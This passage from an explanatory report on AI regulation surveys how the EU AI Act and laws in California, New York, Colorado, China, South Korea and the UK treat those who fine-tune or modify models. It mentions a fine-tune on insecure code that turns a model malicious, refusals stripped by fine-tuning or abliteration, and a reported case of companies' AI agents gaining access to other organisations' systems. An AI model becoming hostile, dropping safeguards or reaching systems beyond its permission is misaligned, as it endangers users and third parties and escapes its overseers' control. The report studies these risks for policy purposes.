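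For the 70-billion-parameter model, the draft threshold was about 700 times lower than the final one. A fine-tuner would have crossed it by training on around 7 billion tokens, which is within reach of a well-funded company that wants to teach a model a new language or a large body of law. The insecure-code fine-tune would still have been about 4,000 times too small to cross it.

The draft rule about passing 10^25 FLOP covered a case that the final version does not. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and a second company adds 1.2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^25. Under the draft, the second company would have had to assess the systemic risks if it knew, or should have known, the original compute. The AI Office reasoned that nobody else would have done so, since the original model was not in the systemic-risk class. Under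 the final criterion, the second company falls well below the threshold because it added only 13% of the original compute.

The draft also stated that a fine-tuner who took on systemic-risk duties would have to reassess the whole modified model. The final guidelines omit this statement but don't limit those duties either. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm's comparison of the two versions, summarises a modifier's duties in the final version as limited to the modification. That limit is clearly right for documentation and copyright, but it is harder to apply to systemic risk because a modification can change how the original model's abilities are used.

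The July 2025 version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appears to be still in force, since it was the version on the Commission's download page on 1 May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July. These dates are weak evidence of a revision, because the threshold it describes is the 10^23 FLOP of the 2025 text, and the Commission published that text on 18 July 2025. The Commission has said it may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change.

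### The separate rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. A system is high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

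Under Article 25, someone other than the original provider can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting their name on it, by substantially modifying it, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. According to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on the market or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

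Whether a modification to an AI system is substantial does not depend on compute. For example, a recruitment agency might buy a system that ranks job applicants and fine-tune it on 2,000 of its own past hiring decisions. If those decisions favoured men, the system may now do so too, and may no longer meet requirements it met before. Hacker and Holweg consider that this kind of fine-tuning can be a substantial modification if it significantly alters the system's behaviour or risks. If so, the agency would become the provider of the system and would need a new conformity assessment, even though the fine-tune was far too small to make it the provider of a new model.

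Training is not necessary either, because use matters more than technique in this part of the law. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its personnel department starts screening applicants with ChatGPT, even if people check every result.

If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial, so the provider can avoid repeated assessments. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this will help much with fine-tuning. They know of no technique that can set limits in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they do not expect one soon. The experiments with bird names and number lists support their caution.

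*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, published in June 2026 by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a modification may affect the original provider as well as the new one. Companies outside the high-risk areas may have to support a customer who has moved into one. The paper adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to discern, which makes it harder to tell when someone has changed it.

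Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Mayer Brown, a 2026 EU law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. It also exempts systems already in service on those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment agency that fine-tuned an old system in 2028 could therefore bring it under the Act if the authorities treated the fine-tuning as a significant design change.

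### Should compute decide?

Compute is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, the calculation takes minutes, and two people with the same figures will get the same answer. A compute threshold also spares hundreds of thousands of small projects from a provider's obligations. Critics argue that it measures the wrong thing and that companies can get round it.

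#### Ways round the threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos about compute thresholds in general, examines the second problem. It discusses techniques, including fine-tuning and reusing existing models, that preserve or raise a model's capabilities with less training compute. A law that counts only training compute could miss the resulting models.

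One gap in the one-third criterion is that successive fine-tuners can exceed it together without any of them exceeding it alone. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original training compute, the last model has received 90% more training than the first. The guidelines do not explain how to treat successive modifications, although fine-tuning someone else's fine-tune is common on Hugging Face.

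When a developer distills a large model into a smaller one, the European Commission does not require them to count the compute that went into the larger model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a distilled model that inherits the abilities of a model above a compute threshold should normally be treated as having those abilities, regardless of how much compute its own training used. This requires the regulator to assess what the model can do, which the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

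These loopholes matter most for changes to a model's capabilities, because a company planning a multi-trillion-token modification might structure it to stay below the threshold. A 6,000-example fine-tune is already millions of times below the threshold, so its developers don't need the loopholes.

#### Consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning" to assess whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. In general, a team doing consequence scanning lists the intended and unintended effects of a change before making it, and decides which ones to prevent. Hacker and Holweg pair this with failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection.

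They also propose using the same dividing line for product liability, so that a new provider under the AI Act would also be a new manufacturer.

The pump maker's fine-tune may look harmless, but a wrong instruction about releasing pressure could injure a technician. Hacker and Holweg give a similar example of a system that endangers workers by relying on outdated maintenance documents. A scan would probably identify the danger in the pump maker's case, and the company could address it by testing the relevant answers. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether this danger should make the pump maker a provider, because the question is one of degree.

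The insecure-code case shows why a scan based on reading the data and thinking about consequences needs to be followed by tests of the trained model. A team that knew its examples contained security flaws would expect flawed code, but before 2025 it would have had little reason to predict that the model would also recommend violence. A well-informed team might predict this today, but a team that did not know its code was flawed would still miss both problems.

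#### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the models directly. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, commissioned their study to help decide when a modified model is a new one, but the study does not represent the Commission's position. The team compares the original and modified models in two ways.

The method they prefer gives each model a capability profile, a score in each of four broad areas of ability. The distance between the profiles is the sum of the differences:

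d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|,

where o₁ to o₄ are the original model's scores and a₁ to a₄ are the altered model's. If the scores went from 5, 4, 6 and 3 to 5.5, 4, 5.8 and 3, for example, the distance would be 0.7. A regulator would treat the altered model as new if the distance exceeded a chosen threshold. One advantage is that small changes in the same direction add up, so the measure could track a chain of fine-tunes.

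The second method compares the models' answers question by question on multiple-choice tests. It uses a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer by chance. Suppose two models choose from four options, each is right 80% of the time, and they give the same answer to 90% of the questions. Two unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and make the same mistake on just over 1%, so expected agreement is about 65%. The score is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71, where 1 would mean identical answers. Because the two models are equally accurate, their capability profiles could be the same even though they disagree on one question in ten.

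Neither method includes a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues left that choice to policymakers because it depends on how many modified models the law should cover. They also suggest looking for indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute or data, and testing how well these predict the measured change. The Commission's one-third criterion is such an indicator, but the guidelines lack experimental evidence of how well it predicts that change.

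The preferred method has a serious gap in the insecure-code case, because a model can become malicious while its capability profile barely changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (what it tends to do rather than what it can do) may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the idea to future work. The tests that Domingues and colleagues used for deception, discrimination and other behaviours could be a starting point.

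The table applies each test to the two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter model. All the entries except the compute results are predictions, because nobody has run the comparisons behind them.

| Test | Pump manuals | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of original compute | Not a new provider | Not a new provider |
| Consequence scanning | Might flag danger to technicians | Would flag unsafe code if the team knew of it; could miss the wider effect |
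| Capability profile | Little change | Little change |
| Question-by-question comparison | Some change if the test covers pumps | Some change if the test covers harmful conduct |
| Propensity profile | Little change | Clear change, if someone develops the test |

The one-third criterion takes almost no effort to apply and gives a sensible result for the pump maker. It misses the insecure-code case, which only a test of the model's behavior would reliably catch.

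If such a test were the legal trigger, however, every fine-tuner would in effect have to test its model to find out whether it had any duties. That would include the many people whose models hardly anyone uses. If the trigger is compute, most fine-tuners can rule themselves out before they start.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require changes and have a model recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small fine-tuner who became a provider could be fined up to €15 million. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

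The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of companies in the dozens. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not identify the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

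The companies publicly linked to the requests are original developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned the two companies after their AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems during the summer. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

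No fine-tuner is publicly known to have received a request, fine or other order as the provider of a modified model. One could be among the unnamed recipients, but that is unlikely because the Commission set the one-third criterion expecting few fine-tuners to meet it.

The AI Office would also struggle to supervise many more providers. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect. Roughly 200 Qwen derivatives appear every day. If each had a new provider, each member of the unit would have to supervise five or six more providers every day from that one family of models.

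National authorities, which will handle much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, are behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission who their single point of contact would be, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Draft rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Each of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. This could help the AI Office fine a large developer even if the investigation is slow, but it would be less useful against an anonymous account that had posted a model and disappeared.

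For now, fine-tuners are more likely to contact the AI Office than to be contacted by it. The office has opened a complaint channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. A fine-tuner who turns a model into a product can use this channel to report the original developer if it has not supplied the documentation the Act requires.

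## Which other laws reach people who modify models?

None of the laws below requires permission just to fine-tune a model. California and New York regulate the most advanced models through compute thresholds that exclude nearly every fine-tuner. Colorado and China regulate the service that uses the modified model, while the UK and the EU have legislated against tools for making certain sexual images, however those tools were made. The rule most likely to affect an ordinary American fine-tuner is a California law on disclosing training data.

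### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with separate rules for fine-tuned models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and given the fine-tuner a developer's duties.

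Smaller fine-tunes would have produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), derivatives in the July version of the bill also included copies modified after training by means other than fine-tuning, so abliteration would have produced a derivative too. Legislators added the $10 million condition late, and a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version includes only the compute figure.

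Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations,

just enough for the bill to cover it. A fine-tuner would have needed about 12.5 trillion tokens to reach 3 × 10^25. The 6,000 insecure-code examples, at the 1.8 million tokens assumed earlier, would have fallen short by a factor of about seven million.

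The $10 million condition would probably have made little difference at first. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts. If the price of computing had fallen by more than three-quarters, a fine-tuner could have passed the compute threshold and still escaped the law by spending less than $10 million.

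For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the bill's fixed threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the European Commission's one-third criterion. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it was only 3%. The bill would therefore have covered relatively smaller changes to larger models, which makes some sense if larger models are more dangerous.

California's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required the developer to keep its full safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to give the state's attorney general access to it.

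### SB 53 and the customer who fine-tunes

California's current law on frontier models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version. SB 53 has no category for derivatives. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

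Counting the operations used after pre-training prevents a developer from escaping the law by shifting more of its training to that stage. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

The better reading of SB 53 is that it does not cover an ordinary customer who fine-tunes a model, although a court could disagree. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. However little the hospital adds, the resulting model exceeds the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold read alone could cover the hospital. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The hospital has not, because the original developer did almost all of the training.

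The same definition seems to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total passes the threshold, but neither company has used enough compute alone to reach it. The European Commission's 2025 draft included a rule for a similar case, but the final guidelines omit it.

SB 53's duties would be a poor fit for most fine-tuners anyway. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) says the developers covered must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office. Catastrophic risks, as summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, include the death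 or serious injury of 50 or more people and damage of at least $1 billion. A tutoring chatbot that has become more willing to help students buy drugs is a real problem, but it would not cause harm on that scale.

### California's training-data law

An older California law, AB 2013, has no compute threshold. Its main requirement, according to the summary of existing law at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), is that developers publish documentation about the training data on their websites before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes how the system works or performs, and expressly includes the results of fine-tuning.

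A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model into a public tutoring app would therefore probably have to describe its data, even if it used only a few thousand examples. The hospital's internal tool would probably be exempt, because the law covers systems for the public.

Of the American laws covered here, this comes closest to a rule for ordinary fine-tuners, but it requires only disclosure. The start-up doesn't have to test the model, and it can describe its training data in general terms without releasing the examples. Side effects that are hard to spot even in the full data are unlikely to be visible in a short public summary. The summary could still help a copyright holder, or a customer who wants to know whether a medical chatbot was trained on medical records or internet forums.

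### New York

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original version of New York's frontier AI law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, and any model made from one of these by knowledge distillation. A small company could therefore have come under the law by distilling a frontier model cheaply. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule, leaving a definition copied almost word for word from California's.

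New York therefore also counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition, as given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This suggests that a developer counts its own successive rounds of training but not someone else's later work, although the phrase is less clear than California's definition of a frontier developer. Courts in the two states would have good reason to read such similar texts the same way.

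The heaviest duties, including publishing safety protocols, apply only to "large frontier developers". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* reports that the amendment identifies these developers by revenue instead of compute. A large bank that fine-tuned a frontier model would not qualify on revenue alone, because it would also have to be a frontier developer.

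### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act treated anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system as a developer, regardless of how much compute they used. It defined such a modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. The recruitment agency from the earlier example could have become a developer if the past hiring decisions it trained on favoured men.

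That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It concerns automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which covered both developers and the businesses that use their systems.

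The phrase about modification remains, but the test is different. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, someone who intentionally and substantially modifies a decision-making tool becomes a developer if the change makes it a "covered" tool. The developer must then give technical documentation and instructions to the businesses that use the tool, tell them about later substantial modifications, and keep records for three years.

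Under this wording, the recruitment agency might no longer count as a developer, because its ranking system was already covered before the fine-tuning. It would still have duties as a business using the system. A company that fine-tuned a general document-sorting tool to rank job applicants, and sold the result, would more clearly count as a developer. The old law applied when a modification made a system riskier, whereas the new one applies when it brings a system into a regulated use, so the new law might not cover fine-tuning that makes an existing hiring tool biased.

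Colorado's attorney general has to issue regulations by 1 January 2027 explaining what "materially influence" means. A lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 Act as unconstitutional, and the federal government joined its case. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says xAI had 28 days after the repeal to revise its complaint to challenge the new statute.

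### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the order's aim as a single "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order names Colorado's 2024 law but cannot repeal it. Only Congress or a court can displace a state statute, and Jung argues that federal legislation will need support from both parties.

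In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its main clause, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, would bar states from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

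Fine-tuning could fall on either side of that line. It is a kind of development, so a state licence for it would look like a forbidden rule. But people mostly fine-tune models that the original developer has already released, so a state could argue that fine-tuning happens after deployment. If Congress used this wording without saying which model's deployment counts, courts would have to decide whether states could regulate fine-tuning. Colorado's law would be less likely to be blocked because it concerns how businesses use a tool.

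Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Congress does not appear to have enacted either draft by early December 2026, so the state laws stand.

### China and South Korea

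China regulates AI services offered to the public rather than the training of models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an official filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The measures do not cover tools that a company uses only internally.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the filing system. It also allows applications that directly call a model which has completed filing to be registered with a provincial office, a lighter procedure. These applications must display the model's name and filing number.

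The word "directly" makes a company's obligations depend on whether it has modified the model. A business that adds its own instructions and interface to a filed Qwen model can normally register. But one that fine-tunes Qwen and offers the result to the public should expect to need its own filing, because the regulator has not assessed the modified model. Provincial offices handle the applications, and their practice may vary.

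China's filing process includes tests of the model that the public will use, however little compute the modification took. A 2024 technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee calls for at least 1,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. These tests would catch some losses of safeguards that American compute thresholds miss. But the questions mainly concern prohibited content, including political content, so a model that had become more deceptive could still pass.

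South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines. It does not regulate fine-tuning separately. Its special safety duties apply once cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, far more than an ordinary fine-tuner could reach.

Modification can matter under Korea's rules on "high-impact" AI, which cover areas such as health care and hiring. Under a draft enforcement decree from late 2025, a business that built a service on another company's system could rely on safety measures the developer had already taken, unless the business significantly changed the system's functions. A fine-tune that made such a change would remove that option, regardless of the amount of training.

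### Bans based on what a model is for

The UK has created an offence aimed at people who adapt AI models to produce child sexual abuse material. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results. UK law already prohibited the images, but not the models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse material, discovered a web page linking to models that depicted 128 named victims.

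Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating these images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a whole model, a hosted website or a small LoRA file. Prosecutors would not need to show that any training took place, so someone who merged two existing models for this purpose could also commit the offence.

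The offence depends on what the model is for, and the government has said it will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. Someone who possesses or supplies a prohibited model has a defence if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. The operator of a website that hosts users' files is protected if they did not know about the model and remove it promptly after finding out. The government can also authorise organisations to hold such models for testing.

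Section 72 was not yet in force in late August 2026, according to the official text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

A related offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has applied since 29 June 2026 to people who make, adapt or supply tools for generating fake intimate images of a person. It does not cover possession alone. The maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for generating such images, so labelling it "for entertainment" does not by itself protect the maker. Makers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the depicted person's consent. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

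The test would be harder to apply to many of the deepfake adapters that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Reproducing a woman's face does not by itself make an adapter a tool for making intimate images, even though a user could combine it with a model that produces nudity. The case that it is such a tool would be much stronger if its maker advertised it with sexual sample images or posted it on a forum for fake pornography.

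The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two prohibitions: one on AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers using a system for these purposes as well as supplying it. It is part of the same amending law that postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament approved that law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act*.

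Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, for suppliers, the EU ban covers both systems designed to produce this material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. The second rule could affect a fine-tuner with innocent aims. Suppose a fashion company fine-tunes an image model on clothing photographs, weakens its safeguards in the process, and offers customers an app that will now turn a photograph of anyone into a nude image. The company could be breaking the law even though it did not design the app for that, and it would need to test the finished app to find out.

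The UK offences may reach further in another respect. The EU prohibitions apply to AI systems, and a LoRA file alone is arguably only a component of one until someone combines it with a model and an interface. The UK's definition of a "thing" doesn't depend on whether the file counts as an AI system.

These bans work because legislators could name the output they wanted to stop. They would not cover a chatbot that became hostile after training on insecure code, because its maker had no forbidden purpose and the model produces no images.

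| Law | Trigger | Who is bound | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | The fine-tuner; below the line, the original developer | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Frontier developers | Safety reports and incident reports; more for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
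| California AB 2013 | Releasing a substantially modified generative AI system to the public | Developers, including fine-tuners | Publish documentation of training data | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Frontier developers | Published safety protocols, for large companies | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Modification that turns a tool into a covered decision-making tool | The modifier, as developer | Documentation, notices and three-year records | Starts 1 January 2027 unless delayed |
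| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Service provider | Security assessment and filing; registration for direct use of a filed model | In force since August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, or high-impact use | Developers and businesses using AI | Safety and risk-management measures | In force since January 2026; grace period on fines |
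| UK, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Anyone | Criminal ban, up to five years | Enacted; not in force in late August 2026 |
| UK, section 99 | Making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Anyone | Criminal ban, up to three years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, new prohibitions | System designed to make the banned images, or lacking reasonable safeguards against them | Suppliers; users who generate the material | Do not supply the system or use it for this | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

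## Should duties fall on the original developer, the fine-tuner or both?

Both should probably have duties, because each can prevent harm that the other cannot. The original developer knows how it trained the model and can build in safeguards, while the fine-tuner knows what data it added and how the resulting model is meant to be used. Williams and colleagues expect governments will have to require original developers to limit the risks of modification, and may later need to impose duties on some fine-tuners too. Liability law applies to both in any case, and the EU's liability rules change in December 2026.

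### Three ways to assign the duties

If a government placed duties directly on fine-tuners, the regulator could act against whoever made a dangerous change without waiting for the original developer to step in. Williams and colleagues warn that if only original developers had duties, a company barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on that data. The main objection to regulating fine-tuners is that the rule would cover a huge and varied group, many of whom lack the money to comply or the information to find a problem. A three-person start-up, for example, might not notice that its model had stopped refusing harmful requests, and so could not report it.

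A government could instead make original developers limit the risks from modification. It could require them to test how a fine-tuner might make the model more dangerous, vet customers, leave a safety margin for likely changes, or block any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original compute. This approach binds a few well-resourced companies, and some already take several of these steps. Similarly, EU law makes suppliers of chemicals that can be used in bombs check that each buyer has a legitimate purpose. But an original developer cannot predict every modification, and most of these controls are impractical once the weights are public. Strict duties might also push developers to ban harmless fine-tuning or to store customers' conversations for long periods.

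The third option is to pass no new regulation and instead clarify liability law or publish voluntary guidance. Liability costs a fine-tuner money only when someone suffers harm, and courts can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw. Guidance needs no statute, and a government can use it to try out requirements before making them compulsory. However, victims may be unable to prove that a developer was careless, and neither tool lets a regulator stop a dangerous model before it hurts someone. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing about advanced AI in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", and argues for oversight in advance.

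The right choice depends partly on how the fine-tuner gets the model. The table assumes that the original developer runs the fine-tuning service.

| Who can do this? | Fine-tuning service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Say how the original model was trained | Original developer | Original developer |
| See the fine-tuning data | Both | Fine-tuner |
| Examine the new weights | Original developer | Fine-tuner |
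| Say what the new model is for | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
| Withdraw the new model from everyone | Original developer | Nobody, once copies spread |

A duty to monitor customers therefore makes sense for a service. With downloadable weights, the original developer's last chance to act is before release.

Williams and colleagues would combine the options in stages. They want governments to issue guidance now, include modification in any rules for original developers, and watch for harm from modified models before deciding whether to bind fine-tuners too. But in the same paper, they found very few cases in which anyone could trace harm to a modified model. A government that waited for a long list of proven cases might therefore wait indefinitely, even if the harm was common.

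### A filter for deciding which fine-tuners to bind

If a government did decide to bind fine-tuners, Williams and colleagues suggest three questions to pick out the ones that matter:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the fine-tuner has no duties.
2. Did the fine-tuner significantly alter the model's safeguards, either on purpose or knowing that it was doing so? If so, it has duties.
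3. If not, does it have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? Warning signs include an explicit warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. If any of these gives it reason to believe so, it has duties.

A fine-tuner subject to duties would have to register with the authorities. It would also have to show either that its change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. The paper suggests a possible exemption where the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

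The table applies the questions to three cases, assuming in each that the rules cover the original model.

| Case | Safeguards knowingly altered? | Other reason to expect unacceptable risk? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank trains a customer-service model on 30,000 past chats | No | No | No duties |
| A company making a study assistant weakens its refusals by accident | Not at first | Depends on what it has been told | Probably no duties until it finds out |
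| A hobbyist strips the refusals from an open-weight model | Yes | No need to ask | Must register and show that the risk is acceptable |

The bank is the easy case. Its model might misquote an overdraft fee, but consumer law already deals with that, and the filter is meant for much larger dangers.

The study assistant is a harder case because the second question depends on what its maker knows. If the maker tests the model and finds that it now carries out 30% of harmful requests instead of 1%, it knows that the model's safeguards have changed. A maker that never tests may have no duties, so the filter could reward makers for not testing. The third question might still cover some of them, because researchers have published evidence since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. But if general awareness of that research counted as a reason to expect unacceptable risk, nearly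 everyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have duties. One solution would be to require a short standard test of refusals after any fine-tune of a covered model. Fine-tuners could then no longer claim that they didn't know, and most would have nothing more to do after the test.

The hobbyist has duties even if the method was abliteration, which involves no training, because the second question concerns safeguards, not technique. Someone planning an attack would not register, but a regulator could then act against that person for failing to register, without first proving that the model had hurt anyone.

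The first question creates a different gap. If the rules cover only the most powerful models, they miss nearly all the deepfake adapters that Hawkins and colleagues counted, leaving those to bans like the ones in Britain and the EU.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks of original developers

The EU asks some original developers to consider modification of their models through a voluntary Code of Practice. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the Code to comply with the AI Act. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that providers that do not sign must show compliance in another way, and that the Code has transparency rules because businesses that build on these models, including those that fine-tune them, need to understand them.

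Each signatory to the Code of Practice fills in a standard form for every model, covering details such as its training data, computing and intended uses. Signatories keep the form for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A business that builds the model into its own AI system can ask for more information if it explains why. The signatory normally has 14 days to answer, according to the law firm Freshfields. These commitments do not cover free, open-source models without systemic risk, which include many of the models people fine-tune.

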